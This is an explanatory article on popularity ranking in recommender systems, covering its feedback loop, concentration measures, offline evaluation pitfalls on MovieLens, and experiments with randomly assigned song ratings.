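# Ranking by popularity: the simplest recommender and its feedback loop

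## What popularity ranking is and how it can feed on itself

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (films, songs, books, news stories) to show a user. Castells and Jannach (2023) give the usual formal version of the task in *Recommender Systems*. A function f(u, i) assigns a number to every pair of a user u and an item i, and the system shows each user the items with the highest numbers. In a personalised recommender, the number depends on something particular to the user, most often past behaviour, so two people can receive quite different lists. In a non-personalised recommender, an item's number is the same for every user, so everyone gets the same list in the same order. Popularity ranking, the most familiar non-personalised method, orders items by how many ratings, purchases, plays or downloads each has already received.

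Researchers call these acts interactions, and they give two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is an opinion the user states, such as a star rating or a "like". Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system records and someone later interprets, such as a purchase or a click. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011) describes "has purchased" as a unary rating, which has only one possible value. Castells and Jannach point out that such data usually contain no negative values, so an entry is either 1 or missing. A missing entry may mean that the customer disliked the item or never saw it, and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble with popularity counts.

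### The score and its relatives

The popularity score of item i at time t is simply

N(i, t) = the number of recorded interactions with item i before time t.

The resulting list is called MostPop or TopPopular in research code. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) defines TopPopular by the number of implicit or explicit ratings in the dataset. *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) looked at twelve conference papers and six open-source toolkits and found that the widely used version counts interactions in the training data. When the data are star ratings, a one-star rating adds as much to an item's score as a five-star rating.

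People often use "popular" for other measures, and these can produce quite different lists. Take four invented films:

| Film | All ratings | Positive ratings | Share positive | Ratings in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 20 |
| B | 600 | 540 | 90% | 30 |
| C | 300 | 240 | 80% | 150 |
| D | 20 | 19 | 95% | 5 |

Film A ranks first by number of ratings, although half its raters disliked it. Film B ranks first by number of positive ratings, film D by average rating (here, the share of ratings that are positive), and film C by number of recent ratings.

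Film D's lead rests on only twenty people's ratings. The usual fix is a damped average, which Ekstrand and colleagues describe. It adds up each rating's distance from the overall mean, divides the sum by the number of ratings plus a constant, and adds the result to the mean. If the overall share of positive ratings is 70% and the constant is 25, film D falls from 95% to about 81% and film B falls only from 90% to about 89%, which puts B ahead. The fewer ratings an item has, the more the constant moves its score toward the mean.

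A windowed count is N(i, t) minus the count at the start of the window. Public charts nearly always use one. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, notes that the New York Times list is weekly and Amazon's bestseller list is hourly, while the research baseline typically counts every interaction in the training data, which may span more than ten years. News goes stale faster than films, and the popularity baselines in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) count clicks over the previous day or seven days. The choice of window also affects accuracy, as Ji and colleagues found when they tried a one-month window on film ratings.

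### Why so many services and researchers use it

Popularity ranking needs no user profile, so personalised systems often fall back on it for new users. In the simulated marketplace of *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026), new consumers get popularity-based recommendations until the system has better information to use. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, call this a very common strategy. They add that a service may ask newcomers to rate popular items, because newcomers are likely to know them. Popularity counts also combine many people's actions, which keeps them stable when there is little data on any one person. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) gives this as one reason why popularity ranking put a relevant film in the top ten for 26.8%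 of test cases, against 0.8% for a system built on a language model. The comparison somewhat favours popularity ranking, because the language-model system searched only part of the catalogue.

Popularity ranking also takes little computation, only a tally and a sort, and a short caption such as "most bought this week" explains it to users. European law recently added another reason to use it. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from personal data. A popularity list is one way to comply. In *Our compliance with the Digital Services Act*, Moncrieff (2023) announced that European users of TikTok could turn off personalisation and receive locally relevant and globally popular videos instead.

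Researchers mostly use popularity ranking as a baseline for judging other recommenders. Sun examined 88 papers from three years of the main recommender-systems conference and found it among the baselines in 26% of them. A personalised method that cannot beat a single list shown to everyone has not shown that its personalisation helps, and quite a few methods do not beat it, or do so only narrowly. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, tested a preference model on an online wine retailer's transactions. They held back one day's purchases from each week and tried to predict which new categories of wine each customer would buy. A list of the ten most popular categories recovered 7.6% of those purchases, and their full model recovered 9.1%. Two reduced versions of the model, one using only the wines' attributes and the other only hidden patterns of taste,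 recovered 3.8% and 3.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the popularity list's strong result to concentrated demand in Taiwan, where Bordeaux, Burgundy and a few other well-known regions and styles make up much of the market.

Reading and reviewing data give similar results. *Reading Position Is the Baseline to Beat* (2026) reports that two methods based on similarity between readers did no better than popularity at predicting which passages a newcomer would highlight. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a language model that used written user profiles scored between 0.51 and 0.54 at distinguishing an item the user had chosen from 99 others, which is close to guessing. Popularity ranking (MostPop) scored 0.70, and matrix factorisation, an older technique that infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's interactions, scored 0.81. Popularity did well partly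 because the chosen items had about 82 earlier interactions on average and the alternatives about 42, so the count alone separated many of them.

Popularity ranking does less well against a recommender built on rich user histories and years of engineering. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million Netflix users and simulated replacing the company's recommender. Showing everyone the same popularity list cut engagement, the chance that a user plays anything on a given day, by 12%. Random recommendations cut it by 16%, so popularity recovered only a quarter of the gap between random lists and the live system. Basic matrix factorisation cut it by 4%. These figures are modelled, and the team was employed or paid by Netflix, but the model's estimates of how viewers switch between titles agreed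 well with a randomised experiment. Popularity ranking seems hard to beat by much where demand is concentrated or personal data are scarce, but not at Netflix.

### From ranking to recount

On a working service, the count also determines what people see next. The service shows users a list of items sorted by N(i, t). Users look mostly at the top of the list, so the leading items get more exposure. The extra attention an item gets from its place on the page is called the position effect. Some of the users who see an item click, buy or rate it. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it. The service then adds the new interactions to its counts and ranks the items again by the new totals. In a more elaborate recommender, the equivalent step is retraining, which means refitting a model to new data.

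If the page shows the counts beside the items, popularity can also feed on itself through social influence, because users may take a large count as a sign of quality and choose or judge items accordingly. This can happen even when the list is in random order, just as the position effect can occur when no counts are shown.

Suppose two films are equally liked and have 51 and 49 ratings. The site lists the film with 51 first, and that film draws 80 of the next 100 ratings, making the count 131 to 69. If the site had shuffled the order for each visitor, the expected count would have been 101 to 99, so 30 of the leader's ratings come from its place on the page. After ten such rounds, the count is 851 to 249. With more rounds, the leader's share approaches 80% but never passes it, because in this example the first-listed film always gets 80% of new ratings and the other film gets 20%.

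The original lead is almost no evidence that people prefer the film. If 100 people each pick one of two equally liked films at random, an exact tie happens only about 8% of the time, so one film will nearly always be ahead when the site first sorts the list. Under certain conditions, an accidental lead like this becomes permanent, which theorists call lock-in.

What has gone wrong is easier to see if one splits the count in two:

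new interactions with an item = number of people who see it × share of those people who act.

Of 500 visitors, suppose 400 look at the first film and 100 look at the second. If one in five of each group rates the film, the first gets its 80 ratings and the second its 20. People like the two films equally, so the fourfold difference in ratings comes entirely from exposure. Dividing each film's ratings by its chance of being seen removes the difference: 80 / 0.8 = 100 and 20 / 0.2 = 100. This is called inverse probability weighting, and Chen and colleagues apply a version of it to their wine data to avoid mistaking exposure for taste. The method requires knowing each item's chance of being seen. Castells and Jannach warn that researchers often have to estimate those chances from the same skewed records, and that an item almost nobody saw gets a very large, unstable weight.

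Neither of the two obvious changes to the score fully solves the problem. Counting only the latest 100 ratings would give 80 to 20, which replaces the old lead with a larger one that recent exposure produced, though a newcomer would have less to overtake. Ranking by average rating would keep the two films level, as long as a film's rank doesn't affect how people rate it, but a film that few people see will have an average based on few ratings.

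A lopsided count does not prove that a feedback loop is at work. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) distinguishes the loop from popularity that comes from outside the system, through fame or word of mouth. Klimashevskaia and colleagues add price, quality and advertising to these outside causes. A famous singer's songs, for example, would get many plays even on a service without charts.

### Measuring concentration

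Researchers often measure how unequal a set of counts is with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where all items have equal shares, towards 1, where one item has everything. Zielnicki and colleagues compute it by adding up the absolute differences in share between every ordered pair of items and dividing by twice the number of items. At 51 to 49, the two films' shares differ by 0.02. This difference counts twice, once in each direction, so the sum is 0.04, and dividing by 4 gives a coefficient of 0.01. At 131 to 69, the shares are 0.655 and 0.345, the sum is 0.62, and the coefficient is 0.155. The coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 with only two items, and it can come close to 1 only in a long catalogue.

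The coefficient depends on whether the shares are of recommendations or of consumption. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) applies the measure to the items a system recommends. If a site with 1,000 items shows everyone the same ten, equally often, the coefficient for recommendations is 0.99, whatever people then do. The coefficient for consumption will normally be lower, since people also find items by searching and following links.

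The Gini coefficient can also miss changes among the most-watched titles. In the Netflix simulation, switching to a popularity list lowered the Gini coefficient of viewing by only 0.1% but raised the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, by 42.5%. Squaring gives the largest titles most of the weight, and Zielnicki and colleagues interpret the two results together as viewing concentrating on a small group of about equally dominant titles. The Gini coefficient would also be exactly the same if the two invented films swapped places, because it measures how unequal the shares are, regardless of which film deserves the larger one.

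### Prediction, liking and influence

Three questions about popularity are separate: whether it predicts what people will do, whether it reflects what they like, and whether ranking by it changes either. In the example of the two films, a prediction that the first-listed film will get the next rating would be right 80% of the time. The count still would not show which film people prefer, because they prefer neither, and the ranking would have shifted 30 ratings out of 100. If a shop tallied its sales but never published them, the tally might predict next month's sales and reflect customers' tastes without affecting anything.

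Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. To test prediction, researchers can hide part of a stored dataset and check whether the remaining counts predict it, a procedure called offline evaluation. Castells and Jannach describe a circularity in the common version that hides interactions at random: the items with the most training data also have the most test data, so a popularity list is almost guaranteed to do well. To learn what people like, researchers need people's opinions of items they did not pick for themselves. To learn what a ranking does, researchers need comparable groups of people who see different rankings.

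Stored data are much easier to get than willing participants. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on recommenders' tendency to favour popular items and found that nearly all relied on offline experiments, while user studies and field tests were very rare. Evidence on prediction is therefore plentiful, but evidence on liking and influence comes from a small number of experiments.

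## Popularity as a test baseline: the MovieLens film ratings

MovieLens is a website where people rate films and get recommendations in return. A research group at the University of Minnesota runs it and publishes the ratings, so other researchers can compare recommenders without running their own service. One dataset, MovieLens-1M, has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Another, MovieLens-20M, has about twenty million ratings, made between January 1995 and March 2015. Every rating has a date, and the datasets leave out anyone who rated fewer than 20 films.

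### Hiding ratings and counting hits

To evaluate a recommender offline on these ratings, a researcher usually hides some of them, has the recommender produce a list of perhaps ten films for each user from the rest (the training data), and checks whether the hidden films are on it. A random split hides a fixed share of all ratings, often 20%, while a leave-one-out split hides only each user's last rating. The lists normally skip films that the user has rated in the training data, so even a popularity ranking varies a little from user to user. In *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2022), the popularity lists for 5,949 MovieLens users together contained only about 56 different films out of 2,810.

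When each user has one hidden film, the hit rate at 10, written HR@10, is the share of users whose top ten includes it. The hit rate ignores where on the list the film appears. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives more credit for a higher place. A hidden film at rank r earns

1 / log₂(r + 1),

which is 1 at the top of the list, 0.5 in third place and about 0.29 in tenth. If a user has several hidden films, the researcher adds up the credits and divides by the largest total that any ordering could have earned. Suppose four users' hidden films come 1st, 3rd, 10th and 25th. The hit rate at 10 is 3/4, or 0.75, and NDCG at 10 is (1 + 0.5 + 0.29 + 0)/4, or about 0.45.

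Neither number means much alone. A random order puts the hidden film in the top ten 10% of the time when it is ranked among 99 others, but only about 1% of the time among 1,000 others. In *Statistical biases in Information Retrieval Metrics for Recommender Systems*, Bellogín, Castells and Cantador show how such choices set the range of the scores, and conclude that a score is useful only for comparing methods within one experiment. So researchers add random lists as a floor, alongside the popularity baseline.

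Popularity is a hard baseline to beat because, under a random split, the films with the most training ratings also tend to have the most test ratings. Bellogín and colleagues show that, as long as films with more ratings also have more positive ones, no other single list shown to all users has a higher expected score.

### The comparisons of 2010 and 2019

For years, researchers mostly judged recommenders by how closely they predicted users' star ratings. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, evaluated the top of the recommendation list instead. They found that a naive non-personalised method could outperform some common personalised ones and almost match sophisticated ones.

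*Recommender Algorithms*, a student paper by Naranjo, follows the same design and gives the steps and the MovieLens figures. The test holds back a random 1.4% of the ratings and keeps only the five-star ones as test cases, so each test film is one the user loved. It mixes that film with 1,000 random films the user has not rated, and each method ranks all 1,001. Popularity ranking put the loved film in the top ten 29% of the time, compared with 28% for AsySVD, a form of matrix factorisation tuned to predict star ratings. Two methods built for ranking did far better. A neighbourhood method, which scores films by their similarity to others the user has rated, reached 44%, and a factorisation called PureSVD reached 52%.

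The 1,000 random films make the test easy for a popularity list. Most films in the catalogue have few ratings, so a famous film outranks nearly all of the sample on its number of ratings alone. Anelli and colleagues avoided small samples of this kind, noting that later research had found them unreliable.

A second run left out the most popular titles, which in the Netflix version of the test meant the top 1.7%. The popularity list's score dropped steeply, while PureSVD still found about 40% of the hidden MovieLens films. A few very famous films had therefore produced most of the popularity list's success, and Cremonesi and colleagues warned that such films can skew the comparison. The second run is also biased, because a list sorted by number of ratings cannot do well when the right answers exclude the films with the most ratings. As a compromise, Bellogín and colleagues suggest dividing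 the films into bands of similar popularity, running the test within each band and averaging the results. A popularity list then has to recommend as many obscure films as famous ones, and its advantage within each band is small.

By the late 2010s most new recommenders used deep learning, and their inventors regularly reported large gains. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 of these methods from papers at four leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. It compared those seven with carefully tuned simple baselines under the original test conditions, and six often performed worse than the baselines.

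The winners were mostly neighbourhood and graph methods, but popularity ranking won on data from Epinions, a consumer review site. Its hit rate at 10 was 0.66, against 0.50 for a neural method called CMN. The paper that introduced CMN had not included a popularity baseline. Ratings on Epinions were very concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69. On CiteULike, a dataset of saved research papers with a coefficient of 0.37, popularity scored 0.28 and CMN 0.89. CMN also recommended Epinions items that were 8% to 25% more popular than those the other baselines chose, so its lead over the personalised baselines there may have come partly from favouring popular items.

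Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues blame weak baselines for much of the apparent progress. Researchers may tune their own method carefully but leave its competitors on poor settings. If the next team compares its method only with the last neural one, its baseline is weak too. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger follow-up. They reproduced 12 of 26 papers, and simpler methods could outperform those in 11 of the 12.

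Anelli and colleagues then tuned every method systematically in the same way and ran them all on the same splits. They hid 20% of the data at random, repeated this five times, and counted only star ratings above three where the data had stars. The table gives NDCG at 10. Its last column, calculated from the other three, shows popularity's gain over random lists as a share of the best method's gain.

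| Dataset | Random | Popularity | Best method | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.008 | 0.159 | 0.336 | 46% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 14% |
| Epinions | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.164 | 27% |

Popularity beat only the random lists on all three datasets. For Epinions, Anelli and colleagues used data on which users trusted one another, a different part of the site's data from that used in 2019, so the two results do not contradict each other. On MovieLens, an average of about 1.4 of the ten films on a popularity list were among the user's hidden films, compared with 2.7 for the best method. Popularity ranking probably suits MovieLens better than the music data because MovieLens is denser. After filtering, the average film had about 200 positive ratings and the average music item about 15.

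### Popular at the time of the visit

All these baselines count every rating in the training data, whatever its date. Ji and colleagues measured what this costs on MovieLens-20M. They hid each user's last rating and kept the cases from the five years to 31 March 2015, which left 29,431. For a user whose hidden rating was made at time t₀, they compared three lists:

- MostPop ranks films by all their ratings in the training data.
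- RecentPop ranks films by their ratings in the month before t₀.
- DecayPop uses the six months before t₀ and gives recent months more weight. A film's score is the sum of e⁻ᵐ × nₘ for m from 1 to 6, where nₘ is its number of ratings in the m-th month back.

DecayPop gives each month's ratings about 37% of the weight of the next month's. A film with a steady stream of ratings gets 63% of its score from the latest month, so DecayPop is not very different from RecentPop.

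| List | HR@10 | Hits out of 29,431 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MostPop | 0.0462 | about 1,360 | 0.0248 |
| RecentPop | 0.0845 | about 2,490 | 0.0440 |
| DecayPop | 0.0843 | about 2,480 | 0.0441 |

RecentPop found 83% more of the hidden films than MostPop did, though it used no more information about the users. The two newer lists are practically tied, about six hits apart. Dividing NDCG by the hit rate gives the average credit per hit, which was 0.54 for MostPop and 0.52 for RecentPop, so RecentPop got more hits without placing the films any higher. All three lists missed the hidden film more than nine times out of ten, but the catalogue already held 13,415 films at the start of the five years, and ten picked at random would have included the hidden one less than 0.1% of the time.

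MostPop does badly partly because it can recommend films that did not yet exist when the user last visited. For example, a user may have last visited in June 2010, but the training data contain other people's ratings up to March 2015, so her list may include a film from 2013. She cannot have rated it, so that place on her list is wasted. Ji and colleagues treated a film as released on the day of its first rating, and found that new films arrived and users left throughout the twenty years, so the problem affects many users.

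Using information from after the moment of prediction is called data leakage. It usually makes a method look better than it is, and it could sometimes help MostPop too, if later ratings count towards a film that has just come out in June 2010 and will become a favourite. Old ratings also distort the list, because they keep films high in it after people have stopped rating them. Ji and colleagues did not test a running total of all ratings before t₀, so the improvement from removing future ratings cannot be separated from the improvement from dropping old ones.

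This leakage is common. Of the 88 conference papers Sun examined, 30 used a random split and 22 used leave-one-out, neither of which keeps all users' actions in time order. Sun thinks researchers want a fair comparison, so they give every method the same training data and treat popularity as one more model to train, although it would be easy to recount popularity for each date. Personalised methods trained on the same splits also learn from future actions, so correcting only the popularity list would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

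Both splits are still used. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists random splitting as one of the three main approaches, along with splitting by time and using a benchmark's own split. *SplitLight* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for checking datasets, reports that under leave-one-out the training and test periods overlap almost completely and most test cases involve data leakage.

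Cutting the data at a single date stops the leak but can cause other problems. When *SplitLight* cuts MovieLens-1M after the first 90% of its ratings, the remaining 10% span more than two years, or 76% of the period the dataset covers. A popularity list fixed at the cut would be badly out of date by the end. In MovieLens-20M, the same rule leaves 82.6% of the test users with no earlier ratings, so a personalised method has no history on which to base their recommendations.

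Ji and colleagues showed that the usual baseline was too weak, but they ran no personalised methods, so they did not show which ones a stronger baseline would beat. *Discrete-event Tensor Factorization* (2025) compares personalised methods with a non-personalised list of trending items. On one dataset no personalised method beat the trending list, though the scores were very close. On purchases from the clothing retailer H&M, the list beat every personalised method that ignored time. On the Netflix data, it also beat some of the methods that modelled time. Together with the 2026 tests in which popularity outscored language models, these results make a recent count the better baseline wherever tastes or stock change quickly. A new method may look good against an all-time count merely because it has picked up what is current.

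### Light and heavy users

Popularity predicts some users' choices better than others'. Ji and colleagues divided 23,934 people who had joined MovieLens during the same five years into ten groups by how many films they had rated. They counted a film as popular if it was in DecayPop's top 200 when the user rated it. Someone choosing at random would pick such a film less than 1.5% of the time. Among users who had rated 35 to 58 films, popular films typically made up 30% to 60% of the films they rated. The share was far above chance for most people with fewer than 295 ratings, and it fell among the heaviest users.

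Popular films made up a smaller share of ratings in the lightest group, users with 20 to 34 ratings, than in the next group. Yet DecayPop's top five and top ten predicted the lightest group's hidden ratings best of all. Ji and colleagues infer that these users concentrate on the very top of the list. They conclude that people who rate few films tend to follow the crowd, while film lovers follow their own interests.

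Part of the pattern is arithmetic. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a list of 200 films, even one that changes over time, cannot supply most of the ratings of someone who has rated thousands. Even the "light" users have at least 20 ratings, because the dataset excludes anyone with fewer. New users may rate famous films because they follow the crowd, because those are the films they have seen, or because the site shows those films to newcomers. The reason makes no difference for prediction, but it matters a good deal for learning what those users like.

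### Predicting taste or predicting the page

MovieLens users found films by searching and browsing, but Bellogín and colleagues point out that they also found them through the site's own recommendations and front pages, which featured top hits and recent releases. Suppose the front page displays a film throughout March and April. Many visitors rate it in March, which puts it near the top of RecentPop. A visitor in April sees it on the front page and rates it too, and RecentPop scores a hit. The hit rate records only that the list and the rating matched, so RecentPop would have scored the same hit if the April visitor had never looked at the front page and had rated the film because friends loved it.

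A MovieLens date records when someone rated a film, which, as Sun notes, is not when they watched it. A user may spend an evening rating films seen over the past ten years. Researchers therefore can't tell from the dates whether a burst of ratings came from a cinema release or a change to the website. To find out, they would need a record of which films the site showed each visitor, and preferably some visitors who were shown films in random order.

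Counting only high ratings helps a little. Ji and colleagues counted a one-star rating as a hit just like a five-star one, whereas the 2010 test used only films the user had given five stars. A hit in that test shows that the user loved the film, but not that they would have preferred it to the thousands of films they never came across.

Bellogín and colleagues suspect, but did not measure, that most of the inequality in MovieLens rating counts comes from films' fame outside the site. Even if they are right, the hit rate would still be a poor measure of liking, because a film can be famous without being well liked. They demonstrate the problem with artificial data that have as many users, films and ratings as MovieLens-1M but star values assigned at random, so that there are no consistent tastes to discover. When every film had the same number of ratings, the popularity list did slightly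 worse than random, with 0.0077 of its recommendations correct against 0.0100 for random ones. As the counts became more unequal, the popularity list scored well above chance simply by recommending the films with the most ratings, while neighbourhood methods and matrix factorisation stayed near chance.

Asking users directly ranks recommenders differently than testing on hidden ratings does. For *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025), researchers recruited MovieLens users and had each one judge a pool of films suggested for them by a varied set of recommenders. A list sorted by total number of ratings ranked in the middle of the 22 sets of recommendations when tested on hidden ratings, but among the worst when tested on users' interest in watching the films. MovieLens users may be an extreme case, since people who enjoy rating films have probably seen most of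 the famous ones they care to see. Wanting to watch a film is also different from enjoying it, but measuring enjoyment would mean having people watch films they hadn't chosen, which takes a couple of hours per film, compared with a few minutes for a song.

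## Does popularity track what people like? A test with randomly assigned songs

Songs are quick to judge, so researchers can ask people to rate ones they did not choose. In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) had about 1,000 people rate randomly assigned songs and used the ratings to measure the accuracy of a popularity ranking in two ways. Observed accuracy counts a recommendation as correct only if the user liked the item and the test data contain that user's rating. True accuracy counts every recommendation the user would like, whether or not the test data contain a rating. Offline evaluation normally gives only the observed figure.

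### Why ratings are missing

A rating exists only if a user discovers the item and decides to rate it, and either step can depend on taste. Jazz fans come across more jazz than other people do, and someone who finds a song dull may not bother to rate it. Ratings are then "missing not at random", meaning the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Treating the recorded ratings as a fair sample of everyone's opinions will give biased results.

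In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, about how they choose which songs to rate. Their main analysis covers 5,400 people who had rated at least ten of the songs in the study. When asked how often they rate the songs they hear, 94% answered "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and only 37% for songs they felt neutral about. About 65% agreed that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

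Each participant then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer than among those the same people had given while using the service normally. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed quite well, so a change of mood or standards does not seem to explain the difference. It came mostly from which songs people had rated. Marlin and colleagues could not say how much was due to the songs people heard and how much to which of those they chose to rate, because LaunchCast users could steer their stations towards music they liked.

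### Counting likes or averaging them

Cañamares and Castells compare two non-personalised scores:

pop(i) ∝ p(rated, liked | i)

avg(i) = p(liked | rated, i)

The first is proportional to the share of all users who have rated the item and liked it, so it ranks items in the same order as a count of positive ratings. They chose this over the usual count of all ratings because, as they point out, the total provably never gives better recommendations. The second is the average rating, again taken as the share of the item's ratings that are positive.

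An invented service has 100 users and two songs, and everyone who has heard a song rates it. Fifty users have heard song A, and 15 of them like it. Ten have heard song B, and 6 of them like it. Ranking by number of likes puts A first, 15 to 6, but ranking by the share of listeners who like the song puts B first, 60% to 30%.

These records don't show which song more people would like, because 50 of the 100 users have not heard song A and 90 have not heard song B. Song A could have anywhere from 15 to 65 fans among the 100 users, and song B could have anywhere from 6 to 96. Ranking either song above the other requires an assumption about the users who have not heard them.

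Suppose chance alone decided who heard which song. The listeners are then a representative sample, so about 30 of the 100 users would like A and about 60 would like B, and the average ranks the songs correctly. Now suppose A was on the radio all summer, while B's few listeners were fans of its genre who sought it out. Perhaps 10 of the 50 people who have not heard A would like it, and only 9 of the 90 who have not heard B would like B. In total, 25 users would like A and 15 would like B, so the count ranks the songs correctly. A would also be the better recommendation for someone who knows neither song, with a 20% chance of success against 10% for B.

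An offline test would favour A in both cases. Suppose a researcher hides a random fifth of the ratings and recommends each song to everyone without a training rating for it. A goes to 60 users and gets 3 hits on average, or 5%. B goes to 92 users and gets 1.2 hits, or about 1.3%. If the listeners were a fair sample, about 30% of the users recommended A would actually like it, compared with about 60% for B. The test misses most of the people who would like B because they have never heard it and so haven't rated it.

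### When each ranking works

Cañamares and Castells reach four general conclusions about single lists shown to everyone. "Optimal" here means the best any such list can do, though a good personalised recommender may do better.

Popularity works best when the chance that someone rates an item depends only on whether they like it. If every item's fans have, say, a 20% chance of finding and rating it, an item with twice as many fans gets twice as many positive ratings. The count of positive ratings and the average rating are then both optimal ways to rank, and observed accuracy and true accuracy agree on which order is best. This holds whether people rate the things they like more or less often than the things they dislike. (A count of all ratings, however, would put the least-liked items first if people mostly rated what they disliked.) Songs A and B don't fit this case, because the count and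 the average rank them differently. Something besides taste, such as the radio, must have made A better known.

The second conclusion is about the opposite case, where the chance of a rating depends on the item but not on whether the person likes it. Heavy advertising that reaches fans and non-fans equally would have this effect. Ranking by average rating is then truly optimal, because each item's raters are a fair sample of everyone. But ranking by number of ratings gives the best observed accuracy, so relying on a standard offline test leads to the wrong ranking.

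The third conclusion is that the harm the count does in that situation depends on whether items differ more in how many people like them or in how many people rate them. If liking varies far more, both rankings come close to optimal on both measures. If the number of raters varies far more, the count mostly reflects exposure, and its true accuracy falls to that of a random list. The average, which is the right ranking, then scores no better than random in the offline test. Between these extremes, the count's true accuracy is better than random but not optimal.

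The fourth conclusion is that without any of these assumptions, any result is possible. To see what happens on average, Cañamares and Castells simulated 3,700 items, drew the probabilities of discovery, rating and liking at random, and repeated this 10,000 times. Measured by observed accuracy, the count seemed optimal and the average barely better than random. Measured by true accuracy, the count was only just better than random, and the average beat it. This result is weaker than the other three because the simulation treats every combination of probabilities as equally likely, and real markets may be very different.

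### The song experiment

Cañamares and Castells picked about 1,000 tracks at random from the catalogue of Deezer, a music streaming service, and recruited about 1,000 workers through CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned about 100 tracks to each worker and about 100 workers to each track, for about 100,000 pairs in all. For each pair, the worker played the track and reported whether they liked it and whether they had heard it before. Because workers didn't choose their tracks and had to rate all of them, their taste affected neither which tracks they heard in the experiment nor which they rated.

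When all the answers were used, both rankings clearly beat a random list and came fairly close to the best possible single list. The difference between them was not statistically significant, because every track had about the same number of ratings, which made the count of likes nearly equivalent to the share. So likes carry information about other people's tastes when all songs get equal exposure. The result also helps explain why, in the 2010 film tests by Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin, the average rating overtook the count once the most popular films were left out. The remaining films had more similar numbers of ratings.

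The more realistic version kept only the ratings of songs that workers already knew. Workers had found these songs through the radio, friends or other services, so the ratings resemble what an ordinary service would collect. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020), which later reused the data, reports that workers already knew the song in 11,594 of 103,584 cases, or 11%. Cañamares and Castells gave the rankings 80% of the ratings of known songs as training data. They then measured each list's observed accuracy on the remaining ratings of known songs, and its true accuracy on the workers' answers about both known and unknown songs.

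Popularity looked good on observed accuracy, much as it does on MovieLens. But its true precision at rank 1, the share of users who like the first song on their list, was slightly lower than that of a random list, and the difference was statistically significant. The average also did not do very well, but it did better than popularity, most clearly on NDCG over the top ten.

A count of likes can do worse than chance. Cañamares and Castells trace this result to discovery depending on both the song and the listener's taste. Their formula for the optimal list suggests one way this could happen, although they did not test it separately. Suppose 40 of 100 people like a famous song, and 30 of those fans and 10 of the other people have already rated it. The list skips songs a person has already rated, so it can recommend this one only to the remaining 60 people, of whom 10, or 17%, would like it.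 An obscure song that nobody has heard, but that 25 of the 100 would like, is a better recommendation at 25%, even though the famous song has more fans.

They also rearranged the data to separate the two influences. In one version, they gave each song the level of fame of another song chosen at random, so that fame was unrelated to taste. Popularity then did clearly best on observed accuracy, while the average was just above random. On true accuracy the two almost swapped places, though popularity still beat the random list. In another version, they marked songs as "already heard" with a probability that depended only on whether the worker liked them. Both rankings then did well on both measures, with popularity slightly ahead. These results match the theory, except that it predicts a tie in the second version.

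The problem also affects personalised recommenders that lean towards popular items. Cañamares and Castells ran two versions of a method that scores songs by the opinions of similar users. The first tends to favour songs with many likes, and the second songs with a high average. The first version had clearly higher observed accuracy but clearly lower true accuracy.

The results may not generalise far, because the experiment covers one kind of product and paid workers listening to a hundred assigned tracks are not in the same position as people choosing music for pleasure. People may also know more about a film or a book before they choose it, in which case taste would play a larger part in discovery. The averages also rest on very little data. There were about nine training ratings per known song, and many songs had fewer. Cañamares and Castells used a damped average, with a constant equal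 to the mean number of ratings per song, because the raw average would have been extremely inaccurate. Switching a service from counts to raw averages would probably give disappointing results.

### Later tests on random ratings

Mena-Maldonado and colleagues studied the question again using the Deezer songs and the LaunchCast ratings. The LaunchCast data suit it well because they include 129,179 ratings from normal use for training and 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs for testing. The researchers compared thirteen personalised methods with popularity, average rating and random lists, and found observed precision "quite consistent" with the estimates from random ratings.

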